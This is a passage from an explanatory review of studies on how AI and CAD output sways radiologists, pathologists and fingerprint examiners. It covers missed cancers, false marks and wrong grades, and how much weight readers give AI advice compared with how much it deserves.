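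The researchers used eye tracking to test whether readers searched less with AI. On the cancers the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one place) per second with AI and 0.47 without it. The researchers interpret this as reduced search effort, but the difference is very small. AuntMinnie reports a median reading time of 25 seconds for cases with no marks, so the drop amounts to less than one fixation per case. That hardly seems enough to make a reader miss four or five more of the 14 cancers. The missing fixation might have landed on the tumour, but the rate doesn't show where readers looked. It seems at least as likely that they looked at some of the tumours and dismissed them.

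Fixations were also slightly shorter with AI, at 0.54 seconds compared with 0.56, but published accounts disagree about which cases this applies to. Taib and colleagues report it for the healthy cases that the AI wrongly marked, and a passage that Hall quotes from the full paper also describes a quicker look at false marks. AuntMinnie attributes it to the missed cancers, probably by mistake. Hall also quotes the researchers as saying that eye movements did not change when the AI was right.

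The researchers advise software companies to focus on reducing missed cancers, on the grounds that readers can dismiss false marks. This is hard to do just by lowering the score at which the software displays a mark, because that adds marks, which the researchers warn against. The median reading time was 34 seconds for cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds for cases with none.

### What happens when the marks are right

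*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers et al., 2025) describes another eye-tracking experiment, in which 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer, with and without an AI that scored suspicious regions from 1 to 100. The radiologists' average accuracy, measured by AUC, was higher with AI. According to an RSNA press release, there was no evidence of a difference in average sensitivity, specificity or reading time. The AI therefore helped radiologists rank the women by suspicion, but the study did not show that it changed how many cancers they caught or how many healthy women they recalled.

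With AI, the radiologists looked longer at the regions that contained cancer and covered less of the breast overall. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* likewise reports that they spent more time on the areas the AI flagged and less on the rest. This is a sensible use of limited time when the marks are right, but a cancer the AI has missed lies in the part of the breast that now gets less attention.

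The break-even calculation shows how the two experiments can both be right. In the set that Taib and colleagues used, the AI missed 35% of the cancers. If seeing its output lowered readers' sensitivity by 32 points on those cancers, then to break even it would have to raise their sensitivity by about 17 points on the cancers the AI found. With the same loss on missed cancers, an AI that missed 10% would need a gain of under four points. Gommers and colleagues measured the average effect over all 75 cancers, which can improve even if readers do worse on the few that the AI misses.

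Marks do not always narrow a reader's search. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a pilot study of chest X-rays, radiologists found the abnormality sooner and looked at it for longer when boxes were drawn around suspicious spots, but they also spent longer on the whole image. The paper notes that this differs from the pattern Gommers and colleagues found. How marks change a reader's search may depend on the type of image and how the software displays the marks.

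### Which readers lose most

In the UK trial, CAD had seemed to help weaker readers and harm the strongest ones. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) tried to measure both effects in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*.

The researchers scored each reader's ability as sensitivity plus specificity minus one, using the readings without CAD. A perfect reader scores 1, and one who recalls women at random scores 0. The 50 readers ranged from 0.37 to 0.76. The researchers then fitted one statistical model to the readings with CAD and another to those without it. They used each model to estimate the chance that a reader of a given ability would recall a cancer of a given difficulty, with difficulty again measured by the share of unaided readers who missed the cancer. They took the difference between the two estimates as CAD's effect.

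The analysis used the results to choose where to divide the readers, at a score of 0.65, and the cancers, at a difficulty of one half. For the 44 readers below 0.65, CAD raised sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 2.8). For the six best readers, it lowered sensitivity on the 15 difficult cancers by 14.5 points (3.4 to 25.7). That is about 32 more correct recall decisions by the 44 readers and about 13 fewer by the six. The loss conflicts with the claim in the CAD tool's labelling that using it as directed did not increase the potential for missed cancers.

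The 14.5-point loss is less certain than its interval suggests. The researchers call their analysis exploratory, and they chose the dividing lines after seeing where CAD seemed to help and harm. The loss comes from only six readers, whom they selected partly because they had done well without CAD. People selected for a high score tend to do worse the next time even if nothing changes, because some were lucky the first time. On the difficult cancers, the six had recalled 40% without CAD, compared with 29% for the other 44 readers. If that 11-point lead were entirely luck, it would have disappeared on a second reading with or without CAD, accounting for most of the loss.

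Povyakalo and colleagues thought luck was not a major factor, because readers' ability scores were only weakly related to their sensitivity without CAD. That is not very reassuring, since the score is partly based on that sensitivity. They also found no significant effect of CAD in separate analyses of the cancers it had marked correctly and those it had missed, so the reanalysis does not show that missing marks caused the loss.

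Missing marks remain a possible cause, because CAD correctly marked only four of the 15 difficult cancers, and a strong reader working alone might have found some of the other 11. Similarly, the experienced readers in the study by Taib and colleagues, working without help, found most of the cancers the AI missed, so their detection of those cancers could fall a lot when they saw the AI's output.

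## When the AI gives a wrong grade or a false alarm

A wrong grade or a false mark shows the reader an answer before she has finished forming her own, whereas a tumour the software leaves unmarked gives her nothing on the screen to disagree with. She may start from the wrong answer and adjust too little, as people did after seeing the number on Tversky and Kahneman's wheel. She may also look for features that would justify it, which are easy to find in mammograms because overlapping tissue can resemble a tumour. Accepting the wrong answer for either reason is a commission error.

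Some forms of output are easier to check than others. A BI-RADS grade answers the radiologist's own question, so she can check it only by grading the whole image herself. A mark on the image points to one spot, which she can examine and dismiss as, for example, a blood vessel. A ranked list, such as the results of a fingerprint search, gives an examiner many candidates, at most one of which can be right, but its order suggests that the match is near the top.

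### A wrong BI-RADS grade

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system. The AI was a sham, which let the researchers decide which grades would be wrong. The suggested grades were all correct for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

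| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

A typical inexperienced radiologist correctly graded two or three of the 12 mammograms with a wrong suggestion, and a typical very experienced one graded five or six. The group sizes come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), which also reports that the very experienced radiologists averaged more than 15 years in practice. Dratsch told RSNA he had expected wrong suggestions to sway less experienced colleagues, but was surprised that they also affected the most experienced ones.

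The AI was right on all of the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists good reason to trust it. It was wrong on 30% of the later set, and an AI with that error rate would get 10 in a row right only about 3% of the time. A radiologist who took the first 10 as a fair sample would have expected far fewer errors than she then met. Some of the radiologists' reliance on the AI was therefore a sensible response to misleading evidence. The design still resembles practice in one respect, because radiologists also come to trust good software after long runs of correct answers.

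The experiment had no unaided arm. Every radiologist saw a suggestion on every mammogram, so the researchers could compare only cases with right suggestions and cases with wrong ones. That gap has three parts:

gap = gain from right suggestions + difference in difficulty between the two groups of cases + loss from wrong suggestions

Only the last part is influence as defined earlier. Suppose, hypothetically, that the very experienced radiologists would have graded 65% of the cases in each group correctly without any suggestion. Right suggestions then raised their accuracy by about 17 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 20, so nearly half the gap between 82% and 45.5% comes from right suggestions. If they would have graded 80% correctly on their own, wrong suggestions caused almost the whole gap. The gap is therefore not comparable with the 32-point loss in the study by Taib and colleagues,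 because that study also measured the same readers without AI.

Even so, the wrong suggestions must have done some harm. Random guessing among grades 1 to 5 would be correct 20% of the time, and inexperienced radiologists would surely do better than that on their own. Difficulty alone could explain their low score only if the 12 mammograms were extraordinarily hard.

The three groups of radiologists did almost equally well when the suggestion was right and differed mainly when it was wrong. The researchers also scored how strongly each radiologist leaned towards suggestions that were too high. The average was 4.0 for inexperienced radiologists, 2.4 for moderately experienced ones and 1.2 for very experienced ones. Less skilled people should give a second opinion more weight, but doing so also makes them less likely to catch its errors.

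The percentages do not show how many patients would have been harmed. Giving grade 2 when the right answer is 1 counts as an error, but neither grade leads to a recall. Sánchez reviewed this experiment among others and concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single or weakly designed studies, which do not establish how large the effect is.

### A false mark on a brain scan

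*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) included readings without AI. A cerebral aneurysm is a bulge in a brain artery that can burst, and MR angiography is a scan that shows the arteries. Nine radiologists judged 20 scans twice, at least four weeks apart. In each session they used commercial AI software for half the scans and not for the other half, so practice between sessions affected both conditions.

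Ten scans had at least one false mark, usually on a harmless loop or a funnel-shaped widening of an artery. The other ten had only correct marks. As in the mammography experiment, the radiologists first saw examples in which the AI was right, in this case five. They were also told to look at its marks before the original scan, the order most likely to make them anchor on its suggestions.

For each stretch of artery, the radiologists rated an aneurysm as certainly absent, likely absent, likely present or certainly present. Each group of three gave 30 ratings of places the AI had falsely marked.

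| Radiologists | Rated certainly absent without AI | Rated certainly absent with the false mark |
|---|---|---|
| 3 inexperienced | 63.3% (19 of 30) | 23.3% (7 of 30) |
| 3 moderately experienced | 60.0% (18 of 30) | 46.7% (14 of 30) |
| 3 very experienced | 63.3% (19 of 30) | 63.3% (19 of 30) |

The influence was 40 percentage points for inexperienced readers and zero for very experienced ones. Most of the ratings that rose had been "certainly absent" without the AI, so the marks also swayed readers who had been certain. However, the groups were tiny, and the 13-point fall among moderately experienced readers could easily be due to chance.

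Not every raised rating would have become a false diagnosis, because "likely absent" still counts as no aneurysm. The inexperienced readers' specificity fell from 81% to 66%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Their advice to patients changed more clearly, from recommending a follow-up MRI for nine of the 30 falsely marked places without the AI to 21 with it. The other two groups' recommendations barely changed.

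The software's correct marks helped the same readers. The inexperienced radiologists found 69% of the aneurysms without AI and all of them with it, a gain of 11 detections out of a possible 36. Averaging the results for correct and wrong marks would hide both this gain and the extra scans.

The very experienced readers' results also show why a gap in performance between right and wrong AI output can be a misleading measure of the AI's influence. With the AI, they detected 97% of the real aneurysms but gave a clean rating to only 63% of the falsely marked places. This gap of about 34 points is close to the 37 points for very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment, yet the false marks had not changed the readers' clean ratings. The two percentages use different cut-offs, so the match in size is partly coincidence. But some harmless loops of artery look suspicious with or without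 a mark.

Experience may protect more against a false mark than against a wrong grade. An expert can inspect the marked place and recognise a loop, but a wrong BI-RADS grade doesn't show her where to look. These two studies are not enough to confirm this, because they differ in organ, scale and design, and their most experienced groups had only three and five members.

A radiologist can also act on a false mark without believing it. Two readers told Kim and colleagues that they would feel bound, for legal reasons, to follow up anything the AI flagged, even if they doubted there was an aneurysm. Another said that referring doctors are unsettled when they hear of an AI finding, so the radiologist has to justify disagreeing with the AI.

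Most flags in ordinary use are false. If 2% of people scanned have an aneurysm, software with 91.2% sensitivity and 83.5% specificity, the study's figures, will raise a false alarm on about 16% of all scans. Only about one flagged scan in ten will show a real aneurysm. If radiologists follow up even a modest share of the false alarms, many healthy people will have needless follow-up scans.

### An AI that makes readers recall fewer women

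An AI's stated answer can also make readers less suspicious. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used 758 mammograms from a Stockholm hospital, half of them from women who were diagnosed with cancer within two years. Three radiologists double-read the mammograms with a consensus discussion, first without AI and six weeks later with it. The AI showed them a score for each mammogram, marked suspicious areas and labeled the mammogram positive or negative. The researchers set its threshold in advance to match the specificity of an average radiologist in ordinary screening.

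| Who judged the 758 mammograms | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original radiologists, during ordinary screening | 61% | 98% |
| Study radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

The researchers did not tell the study radiologists that half the women had cancer, but they think the radiologists gradually noticed and became quicker to suspect cancer. Other differences may have contributed. The original radiologists were different people and, unlike the study radiologists, could see each woman's biopsy history and any symptoms she had reported.

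With AI, both figures moved towards the software's own. The radiologists in the study missed 39 cancers that they had found without AI and found 16 that they had missed without it, a net loss of 23. They also recalled 71 fewer healthy women. In individual readings, they changed their assessment from positive to negative 168 times and from negative to positive only six times. Of the 168 changes to negative, 111 were correct and 57 involved women with cancer.

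Nearly all the reversals were on mammograms that the radiologists had graded 3, the middle of the study's five-point scale. They reversed their reading much less often when they had graded an image 4 or 5. Reversals also varied with the type of abnormality. Two radiologists who shared one reader position dropped 29% of positive readings with architectural distortion, a subtle disturbance in the pattern of the tissue, but only 8% of those with calcifications, which are small, bright deposits.

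Al-Bazzaz and colleagues distinguish this kind of shift, in which false alarms fall while missed cancers rise, from a general increase in errors caused by trusting wrong output. A programme could use the shift deliberately to bring unusually cautious or unusually lax readers closer together. In this experiment, the AI may largely have restored the caution about raising an alarm that the enriched test set had removed. Readers in ordinary screening do not start from a specificity of 67%, so we cannot predict the same losses and gains there from this study. All the readings without AI also came first, so a change in the readers over six weeks could explain part of the result.

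The experiment offers little evidence on false alarms, because the AI wrongly flagged only 15 of the 379 healthy women. It does show that the direction of the AI's influence depends on whether its threshold for flagging a woman is higher or lower than the reader's. A reader tends to recall fewer women when the AI flags fewer than she would.

### A wrong estimate under time pressure

Pathologists often estimate the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample, usually by eye and in a hurry. Some DNA tests are reliable only if that percentage is at least 25%. If a pathologist overestimates it, the test may miss a mutation and lead to the wrong treatment.

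In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate on screen. Half the images in each round had a 10-second countdown. The AI was a real cell-counting model that did well on about half the images and made substantial errors on the others.

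The AI reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. However, when experts switched to the AI's answer on whether a sample was above or below 25%, they went from right to wrong slightly more often (38 times) than from wrong to right (29 times).

The researchers divide the 38 by all 560 aided estimates and report an automation bias rate of 7%. The 560 include all the cases on which the AI was right, so 7% is not the chance that an expert follows the AI when it is wrong. To use invented figures, if the AI had put five of the 20 images on the wrong side of the line and the experts alone had judged those images correctly four-fifths of the time, there would have been 112 chances to be misled, and the same 38 errors would be a rate of 34%. But an expert estimating the same image twice will sometimes cross the 25% line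 by chance, so the AI did not cause all 38.

Time pressure did not make these errors more common, with 19 in each condition. The final estimate in these cases was on average 27.8 points from the truth with the countdown and 19.4 points without it. The researchers interpret this as more severe automation bias, but the errors varied widely, and with 19 in each group, the eight-point difference could easily be chance. The researchers also note that real pathologists face a heavy caseload rather than a countdown.

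In *Stuck on Suggestions*, a longer analysis of the same experiment, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) modelled each final estimate as a weighted mix of the expert's first estimate (0.55) and the AI's (0.44). The AI's weight was 0.48 under the countdown and 0.41 without it. They interpret this as anchoring that grows stronger when people are rushed.

Some of the AI's apparent weight would appear even if the experts had never seen its estimates. Suppose a sample is 40% tumour, an expert's first estimate happens to be 30%, and the AI's is 42%. Two weeks later, her second estimate would probably be closer to 40% even without the AI, but the model would attribute the change to the AI. A repeat round without AI would have shown how much of the 0.44 this explains.

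The longer analysis also found that experts with more years in practice relied less on the AI. The measure of reliance runs from 0 to 1 and fell by 0.06 for each step up through four bands of experience, or 0.18 between the least and most experienced. But the measure ignores the direction of a change. An expert who first says 30%, sees the AI's 50% and then answers 20% scores 0.25 for reliance, although she moved away from the AI's answer. Less experienced experts may therefore have scored higher only because their answers were less consistent from one round to the next. Only two of the 28 experts had under five years' experience.

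### A ranked list of fingerprints

When police find a fingerprint at a crime scene, software can search a database of millions of prints and return the most similar ones in order. A human examiner then compares each candidate with the print from the scene and decides whether they match. A large database makes close lookalikes more likely. Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, a report to the US Department of Justice, describe this as a factor in the mistaken identification in the Madrid bombing case. (AFIS stands for automated fingerprint identification system.)

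Dror, Wertheim and colleagues sent 23 working fingerprint examiners lists of 10 or 20 candidates for each of 160 prints of medium or low quality. The examiners made 55,200 comparisons in total. They believed this was ordinary casework, so, unlike the radiologists and pathologists, they could not have acted differently because they knew they were in an experiment. About half the lists contained the true match, which the researchers had placed at the top, near the top, near the bottom or at the bottom. The researchers later published the work in a journal as *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science* (2012).

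Examiners missed 26.2% of the true matches at the top of the list and 26.3% at the bottom, so position alone made no difference. But they spent longest on a match listed first, and when they compared quickly, they were more likely to miss one lower down. The order of the list seems to have affected their attention more than their final decisions.

The examiners also declared 49 false matches, mostly with the first or second candidate. In 37 of these cases, the examiner had reported more than one match on the same list. At most one could be correct, so the examiner may have misclicked. The remaining 12 were still concentrated near the top of the list.

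This does not quite show that position caused the errors, because the researchers moved only the true match. The other candidates near the top were still the ones the software had scored as most similar. Dror and Wertheim reply that some of the false matches came from lists in which the true match was lower down. An examiner could still have failed to recognise a poor-quality true match and chosen the closest lookalike, wherever it was on the list.

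Their next experiment shuffled the order of some lists to separate the effect of position from that of similarity. Examiners missed more true matches on the shuffled lists, and on lists of 10 they also made more false identifications. In a third experiment, shuffling did not affect missed matches. Altering the software's similarity scores had little consistent effect on errors. The evidence for an effect of order is suggestive, and the effect on false identifications is based on very few errors.

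### Rejecting false alarms and finding what the AI missed

Fingerprint examiners wrongly accepted fewer than one in 1,000 of the candidate prints that did not match. They expect almost every candidate to be wrong, so rejecting one is routine. Mammogram readers get similar practice because their software marks many harmless spots. Each mark also shows them exactly where to look, but they have no mark to guide them to a cancer the software missed.

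In the eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues, readers using AI got a median of 39% right both for healthy women it had wrongly marked and for cancers it had missed. But the AI had worsened only their detection of cancers. According to Diagnostic Imaging (2026), false marks pose comparatively little risk to radiologists' judgment. This is reasonable as a claim about the AI's influence, but these readers still recalled about six in ten of the healthy women with false marks.

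The earlier CAD experiment by Alberdi and colleagues had a similar result. Readers using CAD did worse on the cancers it had left unmarked but not on the healthy cases it had marked. In both studies, a general reluctance to recall women could explain part of the pattern.

People may also reject an AI's errors more readily than a colleague's. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared second readers who followed either an AI or a human first reader. When the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that reading came from the AI. The second readers also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly flagged, so some of this advantage may come from a general distrust of the software.

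The researchers in the aneurysm study did not test scans on which the AI had missed an aneurysm, so the study cannot add to the comparison. Their readers' comments suggest what might have happened with such scans. Many assumed the manufacturer had tuned the software to miss very little, and showed little concern about aneurysms it might overlook. They saw their job as sorting out its false alarms.

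## How much weight reviewers give the AI's opinion

In the experiments on missing marks and wrong grades, researchers deliberately included many cases where the AI was wrong, and readers often followed it. Researchers who use a more ordinary mix of cases often find that people give an AI's opinion too little weight. To judge whether people give the opinion too much or too little weight, one has to know how much it deserves.

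### Combining two opinions

Bayes' rule shows how much weight a reviewer should give the AI's opinion. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the chance that a patient has a disease divided by the chance that she doesn't. Each finding multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the finding is among people with the disease than among people without it.

Suppose 1% of patients have a disease, so the odds are 1 to 99. The reader sees a shadow that is ten times as common in people with the disease. The AI flags the image, and its flags are also ten times as common in people with the disease. If the two findings are independent given the truth, meaning that among patients with the same true diagnosis the shadow does not make a flag any more or less likely, both count in full:

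(1/99) × 10 × 10 = 100/99, a chance of about 50%

But if the AI flagged the image because of the same shadow, its flag adds nothing to what the reader has already seen:

(1/99) × 10 = 10/99, a chance of about 9%

Most real cases lie in between. If, among patients with such a shadow, the AI flags those with the disease three times as often as those without it, a flagged patient has about a 23% chance of having the disease.

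A reader who arrives at 50% when both findings come from one shadow has counted the same evidence twice. Economists call this error correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes it as mistaking agreement between two sources for independent corroboration. The paper also separates two effects of overlapping evidence. The overlap makes the AI's opinion less valuable, and a reader who ignores the overlap gives that opinion too much weight.

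### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, measured how radiologists weigh an AI's opinion of chest X-rays. They recruited 227 radiologists, mostly through companies that read scans remotely for hospitals, and used cases from 324 past patients of Stanford's health system.

The radiologists worked under four conditions: the X-ray alone, the X-ray with the AI's predictions, the X-ray with the patient's clinical history, and all three together. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI had used. The AI, a research model called CheXpert, gave a probability for each possible finding but did not mark its location on the image. Before starting, the radiologists saw the AI's output for 50 example patients.

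One group of 159 radiologists read 60 patients' cases once each, 15 under each of the four conditions. Another 33 read 60 cases under all four conditions, waiting at least two weeks before seeing the same patient again. The remaining 35 read 50 cases without the AI and then again with it. For every patient, the radiologists gave the probability of each finding and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The researchers compared these answers with the average judgment of five experienced chest specialists, because most of the medical conditions have no definitive test. "Accuracy" therefore means agreement with these specialists, who could share some of the radiologists' mistakes.

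The main results concern two broad findings, airspace opacity (a patch of lung that looks filled with something other than air) and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest. The AI alone had an AUC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. The researchers calculated that ideally combining a radiologist's own judgment with the AI's prediction would give an AUC of 0.88.

The radiologists did not achieve this gain. Seeing the AI's predictions moved their probabilities 18.3% closer to the AI's, but on average no closer to the specialists' judgment. Clinical history, however, reduced their distance from the specialists' judgment by 4.0%. Radiologists also took about 4% longer with the AI.

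Seeing the AI's predictions had almost no effect on radiologists' accuracy on average, because gains and losses cancelled out. Their accuracy rose when the AI put the chance of a finding below 20% and fell when its prediction was in the middle of the range. Predictions above 80% were too rare to judge.

Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the cases by what the radiologists had thought without the AI. The AI improved the answers of radiologists who had been unsure and worsened those of radiologists who had been confident that nothing was there. This comparison is less reliable, because answers that are extreme partly by chance tend to be less extreme on a second reading. Sorting by the AI's prediction avoids this problem.

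### Too little weight, and the same evidence twice

More information should not make a careful reasoner less accurate on average. To find out what the radiologists were doing wrong, the researchers fitted a model to the readings for which they had the same radiologist's answer with and without the AI:

final odds = (AI's likelihood ratio)^b × (odds from the radiologist's own reading)^d

A perfect reasoner has b = 1 and d = 1, and uses a likelihood ratio that covers only what the AI adds to her own reading. An exponent below 1 gives the evidence too little weight. In the best-fitting model, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so an AI prediction that should multiply the odds by 10 multiplies them by only 10^0.26, or about 1.8.

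Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect. They reserve "automation bias" for people who give the AI more weight than their own evidence. The term usually also covers a radiologist who trusts an AI too little in general but follows one of its wrong predictions despite evidence she could have used.

In the best-fitting model, the radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading. The two were actually correlated, even among patients with the same diagnosis, because radiologists who had not seen the AI's prediction still gave higher probabilities where the AI did. This model's misfit score, where a higher score means a worse fit, was 3.25, compared with 32 and 29 for two models in which radiologists allowed for the correlation.

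Double counting can push even a reader who gives the AI little weight in the wrong direction. In an invented example, 10% of patients have an opacity. A radiologist sees a patch and puts the chance at 60%, and the AI puts it at 30%. If she treats the AI's 30% as separate evidence, it seems to support the diagnosis because it is well above the usual 10%. With b = 0.26 and her own reading at full weight, she would raise her estimate to about 68%. But the AI has examined the same patch, and if it usually gives much more than 30% when such a patch is a real opacity, she should have lowered her estimate. The researchers estimate that radiologists who ignored this overlap would move in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments.

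The estimate of b is less certain than its narrow margin of error suggests. In the model that allowed for all the overlap, b was 0.53, so reviewers gave the AI either a quarter or half of the weight they should have, depending on the model. Agarwal and colleagues registered the experiment in advance but not this part of the analysis. They first released the study in 2023 through the National Bureau of Economic Research, whose working papers are not peer reviewed.

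### When to automate, assist or leave the radiologist alone

For each case, a hospital could let the AI decide, let a radiologist decide without the AI, or let a radiologist decide with it. If radiologists reasoned perfectly, there would be no point in having them decide without the AI, because seeing its prediction could only help them. Agarwal and colleagues used the radiologists' actual behavior to calculate which option was best at each level of the AI's prediction, assuming that a radiologist's reading costs $10 and an AI's costs nothing.

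Whether the AI or a radiologist should decide a case depends on how costly a missed diagnosis is. For airspace opacity, if a miss costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If a miss is extremely costly, radiologists should take part in about 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. The AI did better alone when it was confident that nothing was there, even though its predictions also helped radiologists on those cases. Radiologists did better alone when the AI was unsure. The researchers conclude that each case should generally go to either the AI or a radiologist, rather than to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction.

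Under this policy, no human would check the cases the AI decides, so its confident misses would go uncorrected. The researchers acknowledge that radiologists may also behave differently once they know they receive only the cases that are hard for the AI. The researchers considered one finding at a time, whereas a real X-ray can show several. CheXpert dates from 2019, and a better AI would shift the boundaries. The more lasting result is that a hospital can't assume that a radiologist with AI will do better than the radiologist or the AI alone.

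### Differences between readers

In the groups that read the same patients with and without AI, 48% of radiologists improved on average with it. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024, *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*) tried to predict who would improve, using 140 of the 227 radiologists and 15 kinds of finding. Years of experience, specialising in chest radiology and having used AI tools before did not predict it. The wrong-grade experiment in mammography found an advantage for experienced readers, but it included no readings without AI.

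Skill without AI did not reliably predict the benefit either. When Yu and colleagues measured radiologists' unaided error and their gain from AI on the same patients, each extra point of error seemed to bring about 0.3 points of gain. Much of this link came from the same effect of luck that may have exaggerated the loss among the six best readers in the UK trial of CAD. When the researchers measured error and gain on different patients, the link was no longer statistically significant.

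*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) reanalysed the data on all 227 radiologists and added calibration, which is how closely a person's average confidence matches their accuracy. Among equally well-calibrated radiologists, those who were less accurate alone gained more from AI, and among equally accurate radiologists, the better-calibrated gained more. A plausible reason is that people who know how often they are wrong are better able to decide when to defer to the AI.

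The differences are small. AI raised average accuracy from 90.1% to 90.6%, and a typical difference between radiologists in accuracy or calibration was associated with a difference of 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points in how much they gained from AI. Neither association was significant in a subsample of 140 radiologists. Martin also co-authored the earlier study whose result he was testing.

Radiologists in hospitals differ widely in how often they accept the AI's findings. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists in one American health system who read 117,063 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. After five years with the software, some rejected half of the clots it flagged, and others accepted nearly all. On average, radiologists rejected 30% of the flagged clots in the first year and 12% in the second.

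That fall could mean the radiologists had learned the software was usually right, or that they had stopped checking it carefully. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say their data fit both explanations. Patients' death rates hardly changed, but they are a crude measure of missed clots. Without unaided readings of the same scans, it is impossible to tell from the records whether the radiologists were right to agree with the software more often.

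### Results across many tasks

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone, and people working with the AI. The tasks ranged from medical diagnosis to spotting fake reviews. The paper reports each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, where 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium.

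| Performance of people working with AI | Average g |
|---|---|
| Compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| Compared with the better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 |
| The same, for tasks of choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| The same, for tasks of creating something | +0.19 (not significant) |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

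People usually did better with an AI than without one, but worse than the better of the two working alone. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Someone who moves their answer only part of the way towards a better adviser's will improve but still do worse than the adviser, which is the pattern in the table.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at knowing when to trust it. In one set of experiments they describe, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, both at detecting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds in pictures. People alone were right on 55% of the reviews and, with the AI, on 69%, which was still worse than the AI alone. On the birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI.

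Later work partly qualifies the negative average. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect among studies from 2022 and 2023. But in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same group's automated update of that analysis, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53, from 1,955 results) and again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35, from the 171 results that included the AI alone). Part of this shortfall may be an artefact, because the higher of two measured scores tends to be inflated by luck.

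Most of the experiments also gave people little chance to learn how much weight the AI deserved. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which people learned the correct answer after each case. Compared with the better of the human or the AI alone, the combination had an average g of +0.12 with this feedback and −0.17 without it. The ranges of uncertainty overlap, and none of the experiments varied feedback directly, so this is only suggestive evidence that feedback helps. The question matters for screening, where readers get little feedback on the cancers they miss.

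### Algorithm aversion

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey coined the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015 for the dismissal of good automated advice. *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, a review for forensic science, reports their finding that people who saw an algorithm make mistakes became less likely to choose it over a human forecaster, even in a task where the human forecasters made nearly twice as much error. Researchers have since used the term more loosely. According to *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, some apply it only when people can tell that the algorithm is better, while others apply it to any general dislike of algorithms.

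People discount advice from other people too, so giving an AI's advice too little weight doesn't have to mean disliking machines. Psychologists measure this with the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from her first estimate toward the advice, as a share of the distance between them. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, 1 that she adopted it, and 0.5 that she took the average, which is the best policy when the two estimates are independent and equally good. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* reports weights of 0.35 to 0.45 for algorithmic advice in several perception and forecasting tasks, and of 0.15 to 0.30 among national security professionals. These weights are not on the same scale as b, but here too people moved less than halfway toward the advice.

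In an experiment in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, people took longer to accept advice from an algorithm than from a person, but they agreed with both about equally often.

### How readers can under-weight the AI and still copy its errors

Even a small weight on the AI's opinion can change a decision that was already close. In the X-ray experiment, the typical radiologist treated a false alarm as half as bad as a miss, which implies recommending follow-up when the chance of disease is above one in three. Suppose a patient has an opacity, but the AI's prediction is wrong and, taken at face value, would cut the odds of an opacity to a twentieth. At a weight of 0.26, it cuts them only by about half. A radiologist who was 90% sure of the opacity drops to about 80% and still recommends follow-up. One who was 45% sure drops to about 27% and doesn't recommend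 it, repeating the AI's error.

People also seem to give an AI more weight when they are unsure, which would widen the difference. In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, people relied more on an algorithm's advice as a task became harder. The X-ray study does not test this directly, because its main model uses the same weight for every case. Unsure readers are also the most likely to encounter the AI's errors, since humans and AI tend to fail on the same hard cases.

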